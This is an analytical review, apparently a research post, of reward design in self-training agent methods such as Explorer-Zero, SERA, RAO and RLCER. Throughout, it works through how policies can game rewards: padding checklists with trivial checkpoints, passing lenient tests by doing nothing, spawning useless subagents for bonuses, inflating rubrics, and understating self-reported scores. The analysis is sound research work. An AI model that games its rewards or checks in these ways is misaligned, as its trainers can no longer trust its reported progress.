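Late in ALFWorld training, for example, the proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge and saved "Cool a plate" as its only checkpoint. It then put the plate back and proposed the task "Cool a plate and put it in a cabinet."

A solver that cools the plate and then stops has reached the only checkpoint, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a solver that finishes the task. If half of the rollouts in a group stop there and the other half finish, every advantage is 0 and the solver gets no training signal to put the plate away. According to the paper's appendix, a failed rollout that reaches every checkpoint earns as much as a successful one.

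*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a program to create the checkpoints. The program generates a complete and correct set of data and then corrupts the files that the agent receives, so it can work out the correct state at every stage of the repair. A successful attempt earns 1.25, while a failed one earns at most 0.25 for its progress. The agent also loses progress reward if it destroys work it has completed, whereas in *Explorer-Zero* a checkpoint counts permanently.

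*Explorer-Zero*'s solver learned to finish tasks despite the flaw, as shown by its large improvement on the benchmarks' own tests. This may be because many tasks had no checkpoints, so the solver was rewarded only for completing them. In one analysis of AppWorld proposals, 47 per cent had no checkpoints early in training and 26 per cent had none late in training.

### Padding the checklist

The proposer earns 0.3 for each checkpoint, so it has an incentive to pad the task with trivial ones. The filter counts two checkpoints as redundant only if they record identical changes and their descriptions have a word overlap above 0.6. This overlap is the number of words the descriptions share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two.

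"Create a new playlist" and "Create a new empty playlist" share four of five words, so their overlap is 0.8. If both record the same state, the filter rejects the task. "Make an empty playlist" shares only one of seven words with "Create a new playlist", an overlap of 0.14. A proposer could therefore save the same state twice under these two descriptions and earn 0.6 instead of 0.3. The filter also has no rule against trivial checkpoints that aren't duplicates.

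A published example from AppWorld shows this gap. A proposer with 4 billion parameters saved three checkpoints: logging in to Spotify, looking through the user's songs and playlists, and creating an empty playlist. It then added four songs and finished. The prompt prohibits the proposer from counting logging in as a subtask, but the filter accepted the login checkpoint.

The harm from such a checkpoint depends on the rest of the list. Suppose a task has two useful checkpoints, so solver attempts earn 0, ½ or 1. Adding a login that every attempt completes changes these rewards to ⅓, ⅔ and 1. They are still evenly spaced, so GRPO calculates the same advantages. But if the login is the only checkpoint, every attempt earns 1 whether or not it finishes the task, and the group provides no signal. An unnecessary step that only some attempts take can be worse, because failed attempts that take it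 earn extra reward and the solver may learn to take it.

The average number of checkpoints the AppWorld proposer declared rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training. In a separate analysis in the appendix, the average rose less, from 0.89 to 1.19. Either rise could reflect richer tasks or more unnecessary checkpoints.

To distinguish the two, the researchers used backward program slicing, which starts from the changes that the final task requires and traces the code's variables backwards to find the steps that contributed to them. They compared the proposer with one trained without subtasks. Both proposers took a similar number of steps, but the one trained with subtasks made fewer function calls, and a larger share of its steps contributed to the final task.

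This is good evidence that the proposer wasn't adding detours to collect checkpoint rewards, but weaker evidence that its checkpoints were nontrivial. Logging in, for example, contributes to the task by this definition because it produces an access token that later steps need, yet it is a trivial checkpoint.

The appendix also applies a stricter test of whether each checkpoint is meaningful. A checkpoint that changes the environment passes only if the final task adds a further change. One that only retrieves information passes if the information comes from an app function relevant to the task, so logging in does not count. The number of checkpoints per proposal that passed rose from 0.29 to 0.77, while the total number per proposal rose from 0.89 to 1.19. The share that passed therefore rose from about a third to about two thirds.

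The proposer could have declared far more checkpoints than it did, since it had up to 40 turns per task. But it received only 60 updates in AppWorld, which may be too few to learn to exploit the reward fully.

The filter accepted about 45 per cent of proposals early in training and 80 per cent later. The proposer learned to satisfy the filter, which it had to do to get any reward, but this doesn't show that its tasks became more useful. The share of tasks that used several apps fell from 27 to 18 per cent, although the reward adds 0.3 for each app and the prompt describes tasks across two apps as the most valuable. The checkpoint reward probably didn't cause this narrowing, because the range of functions per task shrank more in a control run without that reward.

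### Self-Challenging Agents: a frozen model writes the tests

The strongest competing method in *Explorer-Zero*'s experiments comes from *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) and checks tasks with written tests instead of saved states. A "challenger" model explores an environment and then writes an instruction, a test function, a sample solution and three failure cases. A program accepts the task only if the sample solution passes the test and all three failure cases fail it.

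An "executor", which starts as the same model, attempts the accepted tasks and trains on the attempts that pass. The challenger is frozen and earns no reward, so training can't push it towards easier tasks or weaker tests. But it also can't adapt its tasks as the executor improves.

The checks reject most of the tasks a small model writes. The researchers tried versions of the method with Llama-3.1-8B in a simulated customer-service environment for a shop. When a task needed only a test that ran without errors, 47.7 per cent of tasks were acceptable. This fell to 9.5 per cent when a task also needed a sample solution that passed the test, and to 5.2 per cent when it needed the failure cases as well.

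One of the researchers then read 50 attempts from each version. Requiring a sample solution removed many impossible tasks, but more attempts passed without doing what the instruction asked. Some tests passed even if the agent did nothing.

The cause is a selection effect. Suppose a challenger writes 100 tests, of which 5 accept anything and 95 are strict, and its sample solution passes only 5 of the strict ones. The filter keeps those 5 and the 5 that accept anything, so filtering raises the share of lenient tests from 5 to 50 per cent. Requiring tests to reject certain attempts removes the lenient ones, and the researcher found no false passes in the version that used failure cases.

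Lenient tests are especially risky here because the main version of the method fine-tunes the executor on every attempt that passes. If every attempt passes a meaningless test, the model learns nothing under GRPO, but this method trains it to repeat whatever it did. People write such tests too. Zhou and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the tasks from an existing airline benchmark because an agent could pass them by doing nothing.

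The most common remaining problem was missing information in the instructions. For example, an agent might be told to return one of the user's latest orders, but not which one. The test accepts only one order, so an agent that picks another fails. Even so, training on these tasks raised Llama-3.1-8B's average success rate across four environments from 12.0 to 23.5 per cent. An earlier method, in which the model proposed tasks without exploring and judged the attempts itself, reached only 12.9 per cent.

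Stronger models still write unreliable tests, but the tests are more often too strict than too lenient. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write tests for 222 agent tasks, then ran the tests on hidden examples of valid and invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the tests rejected 79 to 96 per cent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 per cent of valid ones. On tasks that change an environment's state, including some from AppWorld, they accepted an average of 28 per cent of valid solutions.

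In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, tests that rejected every solution caused at least 88 per cent of these wrongful rejections. Requiring a correct sample solution to pass would catch such tests, but not those that accept the sample and reject other valid approaches. A saved state can be too strict in the same way, as with the to-do item whose priority the description left out.

### Results on the benchmarks' own tasks

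*Explorer-Zero* compares its solver with agents trained by other methods. It adapts R-Zero, Huang and colleagues' method, to treat the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct. The table shows success rates on the benchmarks' own tasks.

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| R-Zero | 24.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
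| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
| *Explorer-Zero* | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| *Explorer-Zero*, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

The benchmarks' own criteria decided success, so padded checkpoints can't have inflated these results. In AppWorld, *Explorer-Zero* came within 3 points of training on human-written tasks. The standard deviations were 3.1 and 1.8 points, so this gap may be due to chance. But these deviations cover repeated attempts by a trained model and don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

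The last row suggests that self-made tasks also prepare an agent well for human-written ones. But the agent in that row trained for 200 steps with *Explorer-Zero* before it started on the human-written tasks, so part of its advantage may come from the extra training.

Training on human-written tasks can also achieve more than 62.7 per cent. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on only 90 human-written AppWorld tasks, and it reached 79.5 per cent on the same test tasks, or 83.2 per cent when allowed more turns and text during testing. The models and training settings differ, so these results don't show how well *Explorer-Zero* would do under the same conditions.

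### What the ablation leaves open

*Explorer-Zero* also compares three versions of its method. A one-shot proposer writes tasks without exploring, and the most common final state among the solver's attempts counts as correct. An interactive proposer carries out each task and saves only the final state, and the full method adds checkpoints to this.

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
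|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot proposer | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Interactive proposer | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| With checkpoints | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

The ALFWorld figures come from a different set of test tasks than those in the previous table.

Adding checkpoints raised success by 14 to 19 points. But it changed both the proposer's tasks and the solver's rewards, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from partial rewards. In AppWorld, the benefit was largest on the most complex tasks. This fits the idea that partial rewards help when success is rare, but practice on tasks with several steps could have the same effect.

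The results also raise doubts about how much saving the final state helps by itself. According to the paper, its version of R-Zero also uses interactively generated tasks but checks them by majority vote. This version scored 24.8 per cent on ScienceWorld and 47.3 per cent on AppWorld, about the same as the interactive proposer with saved final states. The gap was large only on ALFWorld, where R-Zero scored 24.3 per cent and the interactive proposer 65.7 per cent, although on different test sets.

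Two other experiments isolate the effect of rewarding partial progress by keeping the tasks the same. Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on their generated tasks. With progress rewards, its average score on difficult computing and science tasks was 0.29, compared with 0.25 when it was rewarded only for finishing. It solved 11 per cent of tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 6 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test of 18 tasks, in which case the difference is one task. Progress rewards also reduced computing time from 16.7 to 9.0 GPU-hours per training step.

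In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld experiments, success was 1.8 points lower when the model received partial credit for each hidden test it passed. They ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. They used groups of 32 rollouts, which raised the chance that at least one would succeed. With groups of eight and no partial credit, success was 16.4 points lower, though that model also trained on fewer rollouts in total.

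The effects of partial rewards in these two experiments are much smaller than the gain from adding checkpoints in *Explorer-Zero*, so much of that gain may come from better tasks. The models, tasks and group sizes differ too much for this comparison to settle the question. A direct test would train two solvers on the same *Explorer-Zero* tasks and reward only one of them for reaching checkpoints.

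## SERA: a parent agent writes the success criteria for its subtasks

Explorer-Zero checks a milestone by comparing the environment with a saved state, so the proposer has to carry out the task before the solver attempts it. An agent that splits up a task as it works has no saved state for each part. For example, it may ask a copy of itself to find out which supplier raised its prices, and the system then needs another way to decide whether the copy succeeded.

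*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SERA, a method in which one model, with a single set of weights, splits a task, solves the parts, and grades the results against criteria it wrote beforehand. The model could therefore choose easy subtasks, write empty criteria or grade leniently. SERA guards against this mainly by limiting which text each reward trains.

### Recursive Agent Optimization and the delegation bonus

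SERA extends a method that Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, introduced for agents that launch copies of themselves. An agent describes a subtask and starts a subagent to do it, and the subagent can start more. This produces a tree with the original task at its root. Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) trains the same policy at every point in the tree, and gives each agent the reward

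$$R = s + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} s_c$$

where *s* measures the agent's success at its own task, $s_c$ measures the success of each of its *n* subagents, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating work that succeeds. The policy doesn't determine *s*. A program checks subtasks in a crafting game, and GPT-5-mini judges them in two other benchmarks, one on long game transcripts and one on web research.

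Rewarding subagents for their own subtasks helps the agent complete more tasks. In the crafting game TextCraft-Synth, an agent must make an item from ingredients that it may first have to craft. The trained agent succeeded on 89 per cent of tasks when each subagent earned reward for its own result, and on 79 per cent when every subagent received the root agent's reward.

The bonus is riskier because it rewards a parent for the success of subtasks it chose. Gandhi and colleagues compared the formula above, which rewards the share of subagents that succeed, with a version that rewards the number that succeed, using a λ of 0.4 for both. A root agent would earn the following:

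| What the root agent does | Bonus for the number | Bonus for the share |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without delegating | 0 | 0 |
| Fails after delegating ten trivial subtasks | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Succeeds with two useful subtasks | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Succeeds with two useful and eight trivial subtasks | 5.0 | 1.4 |

With the bonus for the number, the agent learned to launch many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and the success rate fell sharply after step 40. With the bonus for the share, training remained stable over the 50 steps of the experiment.

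As in the bug-fixing example, the agent set trivial milestones, and the program graded them accurately. Success could fall too because, as the table shows, failing with ten trivial subtasks earns more than twice the reward of succeeding with two useful ones.

Rewarding the share of subtasks that succeed removes most of the incentive to delegate more, but not the incentive to delegate easier work. A single trivial subtask that succeeds earns the full bonus of 0.4. Trivial subtasks can also offset failures. If one of two hard subtasks succeeds, the bonus is 0.2, and adding eight trivial successes raises it to 0.36. Gandhi and colleagues set the bonus weight λ to zero in their main experiments on crafting and web research, and used the bonus only on the game transcripts, to help the model start delegating. In web research, the judge is also instructed to fail a subagent that delegates nearly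 its whole goal, even if the final answer is correct.

Other systems have had similar trouble. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes agents that launch useless subagents to collect a bonus for working in parallel. Moonshot AI counters this in Kimi K2.5 partly by reducing the extra rewards for delegation to zero over the course of training.

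### How SERA grades a subtask

SERA drops the delegation bonus and replaces the external pass or fail with a score from the policy itself:

1. The parent describes a subtask and writes a rubric for it, with weights that add up to 1. The rubric can't change after this.
2. The subagent works on the subtask, and may delegate parts of it.
3. A separate call to the same policy reads the subagent's record and the final state of the environment. It decides whether the subagent completed the subtask, and gives each criterion a score from 0 to 1.
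4. The subagent's reward is the weighted sum of these scores, or zero if it didn't complete the subtask.

In symbols, the reward is

$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j$$

where *g* is 1 for a completed subtask and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $c_j$ is its score. Suppose a parent asks for four planks. Its rubric gives a weight of 0.7 to having four new planks in the inventory and 0.3 to leaving the iron for another item untouched. A subagent that makes the planks but uses half of the iron might score 1 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.85. The root agent has no rubric and receives the environment's verdict on the whole task.

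Freezing the rubric keeps the parent from changing it to fit the result, but the parent can still write a trivial criterion, such as "the subagent sends back a message".

Lyu and colleagues also exclude the scoring call from training, so training never directly rewards lenient grading. Grades can still become unreliable, as they did in self-rewarding models. The scorer shares its weights with the solver, so training the solver also changes the scorer, and subagents can learn to produce work that the scorer overrates.

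### Training rubrics to rank successes above failures

To discourage empty criteria, SERA trains rubric writing against an external check. At the point where a parent delegates a subtask, the method copies the environment and collects eight attempts at the same subtask. A program or an outside judge labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the policy scores all eight with the parent's rubric. For every pair of one success and one failure, the loss is

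$$\max(0,\; \delta - s_{+} + s_{-})$$

where $s_+$ is the success's score, $s_-$ is the failure's score, and δ is the margin by which the success should lead. The rubric's reward is the average loss over all pairs with its sign reversed, so a lower loss is better. With an illustrative margin of 0.2, four rubrics would have these losses:

| Rubric | Score of the success | Score of the failure | Loss |
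|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: everything passes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Separates them clearly | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Separates them slightly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ranks them in the wrong order | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The trivial rubric has a higher loss than one that ranks the attempts correctly, but a lower loss than one that ranks them in the wrong order. A rubric that separates the attempts by 0.6 has a lower average loss than the trivial one only if it gets the order right more than 75 per cent of the time. A rubric that separates them by 0.2 only needs to be right more than half of the time, because its loss is 0.4 when it gets the order wrong. When the policy can't predict well what success will look like, the loss favours small differences in score.

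This training mostly leaves out easy subtasks. If all eight attempts at a subtask succeed, SERA skips the group because there is no failure to compare them with. When a subtask succeeds half of the time, more than 99 per cent of groups contain both outcomes, compared with 34 per cent at a success rate of 95 per cent and 8 per cent at 99 per cent. A parent that assigns subtasks that almost always succeed can attach any rubric to them with little chance of correction. The same is true of subtasks that almost always fail, where a reliable rubric would be most useful.

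The verdict on whether the subagent finished may also keep a trivial rubric from being penalized. If the scorer correctly decides that an attempt is incomplete, the attempt gets 0 whatever the criteria are. Even an empty rubric would then give 1.0 to the success and 0 to the failure, and incur no penalty. The ranking loss can improve the criteria only when the scorer mistakes a failed attempt for a complete one.

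Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between scores, while the training of subagents also depends on how high the scores are. SERA calculates a subagent's advantage by subtracting the average root reward of the other seven trees for the same task from its score. Suppose a rubric gives 0.9 to a success and 0.7 to a failure, and half of the other trees complete the task. The rubric has no loss, but the failed attempt has an advantage of +0.2, so training makes it more likely. With RAO's external verdict, its advantage would be −0.5. The problem is worst on hard tasks, because when almost no tree completes the task, almost any score above zero gives a positive advantage.

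### Which text each reward trains

Each training step uses only one of SERA's rewards. Out of every 20 steps, 16 train the agents' work, two train the choice of subtasks, and two train rubric writing.

| Text | What determines its reward |
|---|---|
| The root agent's work, including its delegations | The environment's verdict on the whole task |
| A subagent's work, including its delegations | That subagent's own rubric score |
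| The description of a delegated subtask | The above, plus leaf coverage in separate steps |
| The rubric | The ranking loss |
| The scorer's grades | Nothing |

A root agent therefore gains nothing directly when a subagent scores well on an easy subtask. The subagent's score trains the subagent's text, while the outcome of the whole task trains the root agent's text, including its choice of subtask. If the root agent delegates ten trivial subtasks and fails the whole task, it earns 0, compared with 4.0 or 0.4 under RAO's bonuses. The parent still chooses the subagent's reward function, as in riggable reward learning, but it doesn't receive that reward. This differs from RLCER and DR-Rubric, in which a policy writes rubrics for its own reasoning.

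The protection is weaker below the root. A subagent that delegates earns its own rubric score, even if the whole task fails. If the scorer gives higher scores to records with many successful reports, the subagent can gain by collecting reports of easy successes. Its parent writes the rubric, but the same policy acts as both parent and scorer, and no outside check corrects the score.

The parent and its subagents also share weights even when their rewards are separate, so training on the subagents' work could still make the model drift towards writing lenient rubrics.

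### Leaf coverage and the shape of the tree

The rewards for the agents' work don't directly show whether a particular delegation was useful. SERA therefore adds a reward based on the leaves of the tree, meaning the agents that don't delegate. If *R* is the environment's reward for the whole task, a delegation *e* earns

$$r_e = R \cdot \frac{\text{leaves in the part of the tree that } e \text{ started}}{\text{leaves in the whole tree}}$$

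Every delegation in a failed tree earns nothing. In a successful one, all leaves count equally, however much or little they did.

Suppose a root agent has to prepare a soup and a salad, and *R* is 1 in each case.

| How the agents divide the meal | Leaves | Reward for each delegation |
|---|---|---|
| The root agent delegates each dish, and no subagent delegates further | 2 | Soup 0.5, salad 0.5 |
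| The soup's subagent also delegates three ingredients | 4 | Soup 0.75, salad 0.25, each ingredient 0.25 |
| The root agent delegates the whole meal to one subagent | 1 | Whole meal 1.0 |

The soup is the same in the first two cases, but delegating it earns 0.75 instead of 0.5 when its subagent creates more leaves, even if the extra subagents do trivial work. The root agent could therefore increase the reward for a delegation by describing the subtask in a way that encourages the subagent to split it further.

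The extra delegations don't benefit in the same way. SERA compares each reward with the average reward in other trees for the same task. If that average is 0.5, the advantage is +0.25 for delegating the soup and −0.25 for delegating each ingredient. Training would then discourage the subagent from splitting the soup while encouraging the root agent to delegate subtasks that the subagent splits.

A root agent can earn the highest reward, 1.0, by handing the entire task to one subagent, because that hand-off covers every leaf. Lyu and colleagues write that trivial hand-offs score near zero, which is true of a small delegation in a large tree but not of this one. Requiring the whole task to succeed doesn't prevent this, because the subagent starts with a full budget of 20 steps and may do the job as well as its parent would have. RAO's judge for web research would fail a subagent that handed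 off its entire task, but SERA has no such rule.

Lyu and colleagues report success rates but not how many subagents the trained agents launched or how they divided the work. When they added leaf coverage to RAO, the outside judge graded about 24 per cent fewer subtasks for each training step that used its verdicts. This suggests that the reward didn't make agents launch many more subagents, but the drop could reflect either better delegation or agents handing off whole tasks more often.

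*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEAD-RL, a method for training research agents. It rewards the delegating agent only for the final answer, not for the structure of the tree. A separate judge, which has the reference answer, labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report never gets a negative advantage, even when the team fails, and a harmful one never gets a positive advantage, even when the team succeeds. For example, if the team's advantage is −0.8, a helpful report gets 0 instead.

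On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, LEAD-RL scored 2.49 points higher than a version that gave every subagent the team's advantage. Its longest chain of sequential steps was also 24.5 per cent shorter, although no reward depended on speed. A parent gains nothing by assigning extra work under this design, but training needs a reference answer for every question and an outside judge for every report.

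### Results on crafting and cooking

Lyu and colleagues tested SERA with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on TextCraft-Synth and TextWorld-Sync. TextWorld-Sync is their extension of a text-based cooking game, in which several agents prepare dishes in a shared kitchen and may need the same knife or stove. In both benchmarks, a program checks whether the whole task succeeded, so inflated rubric scores can't raise the results. The figures are average success rates over three seeds.

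| Version | Reward for subagents | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAO | External pass or fail | 68.93% | 51.93% |
| RAO with rubric training | External pass or fail | 72.47% | 45.62% |
| Untrained rubrics | The policy's rubric score | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| Trained rubrics | The policy's rubric score | 74.84% | 60.26% |
| Trained rubrics and leaf coverage (full SERA) | The policy's rubric score | 74.31% | 65.07% |

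Replacing the external verdict with untrained rubrics helped on crafting but made little difference on cooking. Training the rubrics then added 2.58 points on crafting and 9.16 on cooking.

Leaf coverage made no clear difference on crafting. On cooking it added 4.81 points, but the full method's results had a standard deviation of 3.48. The gain came from the harder tasks. Success rose from 5.43 to 22.86 per cent on the most difficult level but fell from 92.57 to 84.95 per cent on medium tasks. Lyu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the dependencies between cooking subtasks, which make a good division of work more important. Adding leaf coverage to RAO didn't help on either benchmark.

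They also argue that learning to judge subtasks makes the model better at solving them, because both skills use the same weights. The second row of the table tests this with a model that learns to write rubrics but never uses them as a reward. Crafting improved by 3.54 points, which supports the argument, but cooking got worse by 6.31. On cooking, the benefit of rubric training therefore seems to come from better rewards for the subagents, not from a direct transfer of skill.

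In crafting, the policy's rubrics also compared well with an outside model's. Success was 73.10 per cent when Kimi wrote and applied the rubrics and 74.84 per cent for the trained policy, though standard deviations of 1.11 and 1.41 points make the difference uncertain. With a single general rubric for all subtasks, success was only 67.77 per cent, 4.49 points lower than with untrained rubrics written for each subtask. General criteria would be harder for a parent to manipulate, but they evidently omit much of what each subtask requires.

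SERA also needs fewer outside verdicts, because it uses them only to train rubrics. On cooking, the number of calls to the outside judge fell from 147,800 with RAO to 35,790, and the amount of text it processed fell by a factor of five. On crafting, calls to the checking program fell from 550,940 to 257,960. Training can still take longer overall. On cooking, SERA took about 24 hours, compared with 13 for RAO on the same hardware, because it writes and applies rubrics and makes extra attempts at subtasks.

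These results come from one small model and two artificial benchmarks, so they don't show whether the method works for tasks such as repairing software. "Verified" also means something different in each benchmark. In crafting, a program can check the outcome by counting the planks, but in cooking a language model judges it, because no program can check an arbitrary subtask that an agent invents. Rubric training then teaches the policy to agree with that judge, even when the judge passes an attempt that only looks successful. Zhou's experiments suggest this is a real risk, although in SERA the judge's verdicts don't directly reward the subagents' work.

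### Rewarding rubrics for spreading out scores

The ranking loss needs an outside label for every attempt. A reward based only on the scores would avoid these labels, on the theory that a good rubric distinguishes between attempts. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a reward, equal to the standard deviation of the scores that a rubric gives to several answers. A trivial rubric that gives every answer 1.0 therefore earns zero.

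Lyu and colleagues added a version of this reward to their ranking loss in the crafting game. Average success fell from 74.84 to 65.77 per cent, lower than with either untrained rubrics or RAO. On hard tasks, success fell from 79.90 to 52.45 per cent.

Rewarding a rubric for the standard deviation of its scores can favor bad rubrics. A rubric that gives 0.9 to a success and 0.3 to a failure has a standard deviation of 0.3, and so does one that reverses these scores. A rubric that gives 0.9 and 0.1 to two equally failed attempts has a standard deviation of 0.4, so it earns more than the one that ranks the success correctly. The policy can collect this reward by adding criteria on which the attempts differ, such as how many times an agent checked its inventory. These criteria then become rewards for the subagents.

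Spreading scores did less harm in its original setting. Ding and colleagues trained models to answer medical questions and also rewarded rubrics for resembling ones that people had written. They used an outside judge and trained separate add-on weights for answering and for writing rubrics. A version without the human-written rubrics, but with the outside judge, still improved the answers. Lyu and colleagues suggest that scores in a tree of subtasks vary more with subtask difficulty than with rubric quality. Their scorer also shares its weights with the solver, which may make bad criteria more damaging. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

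A reward can also specify which answer should score higher without using outside labels. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that alternates between answering prompts and writing rubrics. A new rubric earns reward for widening the score gap between two earlier answers, in favor of the one that a frozen judge scored higher under an older rubric. The pairs come from groups whose scores were nearly equal, where that order is least reliable. When the scores are tied, a fixed rule picks the winner, so the new rubric may earn reward for exaggerating a difference unrelated to quality. SERA's ranking loss avoids this problem because its order comes from an outside check.

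### The control that Lyu and colleagues didn't run

SERA's design depends on the claim that the task reward can't safely train rubric writing. Lyu and colleagues argue that rubrics and solutions would adapt to each other, since both come from the same weights, and that rubric scores would rise without any improvement in the work. But they never test this by training rubrics on the task reward. They compare untrained rubrics with rubrics trained on the ranking loss, both with and without an added reward for spreading scores. Adding that reward, which uses no outside labels, does harm, but this is little evidence of what the task reward would do.

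Whether rubrics become inflated, as Lyu and colleagues predict, may depend on how they are rewarded. If a parent's rubric were rewarded with the score it gives the subagent, the rubric with the highest reward would be one that everything passes, so inflation would be very likely. If the rubric were instead rewarded with the environment's evaluation of the whole task, leniency alone couldn't raise its reward. But every rubric in a successful tree, including the empty ones, would get the same credit, so rubrics might not improve even if they didn't become inflated.

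TextCraft-Synth would be a good place to test both versions because a program can check every subtask. The researchers could train rubrics on each reward and compare the average rubric score with the share of subtasks that pass the program's check. If the score rose but the share didn't, the rubrics would have drifted.

Lyu and colleagues don't report how well SERA's own rubric scores match the verified outcomes, or whether the match holds up during training. The nearest evidence comes from a cooking experiment in which the trained agent attempted each subtask twice and kept the attempt with the higher rubric score. Average success rose from 65.07 to 67.50 per cent, and to 67.29 when the outside model Kimi K3 applied the rubrics. These gains are smaller than the 3.48-point standard deviation of the results without selection. The experiment also tests only whether the rubric ranks the two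 attempts correctly, so a rubric that gives both high scores could pass while still rewarding failed work.

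## RLCER and DR-Rubric: policies that write their own rubrics

In SERA, a parent agent writes rubrics for its subagents. In two other methods from 2026, RLCER and DR-Rubric, the policy writes rubrics for its own work. RLCER does this for solutions to mathematics problems and uses the known answers to decide which criteria count. DR-Rubric does it for open-ended questions, which have no answer key, and its criteria get no outside check. RLCER modestly improved accuracy. DR-Rubric also helped at first, but in one long run the reward kept rising while scores on research tests fell by more than half.

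### RLCER's test for valid criteria

Training on mathematics problems usually rewards only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as sound reasoning. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, add a reward for the reasoning:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. Under a different prompt, the same policy reads each solution and writes a rubric for it. Each criterion is worth 1 to 5 points, or −5 to −1 if it describes a flaw.
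3. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, which doesn't change during training, decides which solutions meet each criterion.
4. The method discards criteria that fail a validity test and rewards each solution according to the remaining ones.

Let $v_k$ be the list of verdicts on criterion *k*, with a 1 for each solution that meets it and a 0 for each that doesn't. Let $z$ be a similar list of which solutions reached the correct answer. The criterion is valid if

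$$\mathrm{corr}(v_k, z) > 0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{std}(v_k) > 0$$

So correct solutions must meet the criterion more often than wrong ones, and the verdicts must vary. If four of the eight solutions are correct, some invented criteria would have these results:

| Criterion | Correct solutions that meet it | Wrong solutions that meet it | Correlation | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks special cases | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 | Yes |
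| Defines every symbol | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Uses bullet points | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | No |
| States a final answer | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | None, as the verdicts don't vary | No |

The reward for reasoning is the total points for the valid criteria that a solution meets, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A correct answer adds 1 to this reward and a wrong answer subtracts 1. A wrong solution therefore earns at most 0 and a correct one at least 1, so no rubric can make a wrong solution score higher than a correct one.

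Writing rubrics earns a separate reward. If a rubric has *K* criteria and $K_{\text{valid}}$ of them are valid, it earns

$$r = \frac{K_{\text{valid}}}{K} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a correctly formatted rubric and 0 otherwise. This reward trains only the text of the rubric, and the reward for reasoning trains only the text of the solution. The policy therefore gains nothing directly by writing criteria that its solutions can easily meet.

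### How a useless criterion can pass

Eight solutions are too few for a reliable correlation. If four are correct and each has an even chance of meeting a criterion regardless of quality, the correlation still has a 36 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold of 0.2. A criterion that passes by chance does little harm on that problem, because more correct than wrong solutions happen to meet it, but it rewards a habit that won't help on the next problem. Testing each criterion on a second set of solutions would catch many of these.

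The formula also rewards criteria that name the answer. If the correct answer is 149, the criterion "concludes that there are 149" has a correlation of 1 with correctness. It would earn full credit as valid, although it only repeats the reward for the final answer and gives no information about the reasoning. The prompt specifies criteria about planning, checking, clarity and efficiency, which discourages criteria that name the answer.

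Taken literally, the published test also mishandles flaws. The verifier answers yes when a flaw is present, so a flaw passes the test only if it is more common in correct solutions. The method then deducts points for it. A flaw typical of wrong solutions correlates negatively with correctness and fails the test. The code may correct for this, but the paper's formulas don't. Two of the five criteria in Sheng and colleagues' example rubric describe flaws.

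When all eight solutions are correct or all are wrong, the correlation is undefined. RLCER therefore can't give useful guidance on problems the policy never solves, where a reward for partial progress would help most.

### A higher reward for fewer criteria

The rubric's reward depends on the share of its criteria that are valid, so the policy can raise the reward by writing fewer criteria. Suppose the policy can think of ten criteria for a problem: two with an 80 per cent chance of being valid, three with a 60 per cent chance and five with a 30 per cent chance.

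| What the policy writes | Expected number of valid criteria | Expected share that is valid |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| The best five | 3.4 | 0.68 |
| The best one | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The policy can raise its expected reward by leaving out any criterion with a below-average chance of success, so it does best by writing only its safest one. This raises the rubric's reward but gives the solutions less guidance.

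The prompt asks for 5 to 15 criteria, but the reward formula has no minimum. The format reward could enforce one, but Sheng and colleagues mention using it only to make sure that a program can read the rubric and to reinforce an instruction that the solution being reviewed must score below the midpoint of its rubric. The policy reports that score itself, so it could satisfy the instruction by understating the score.

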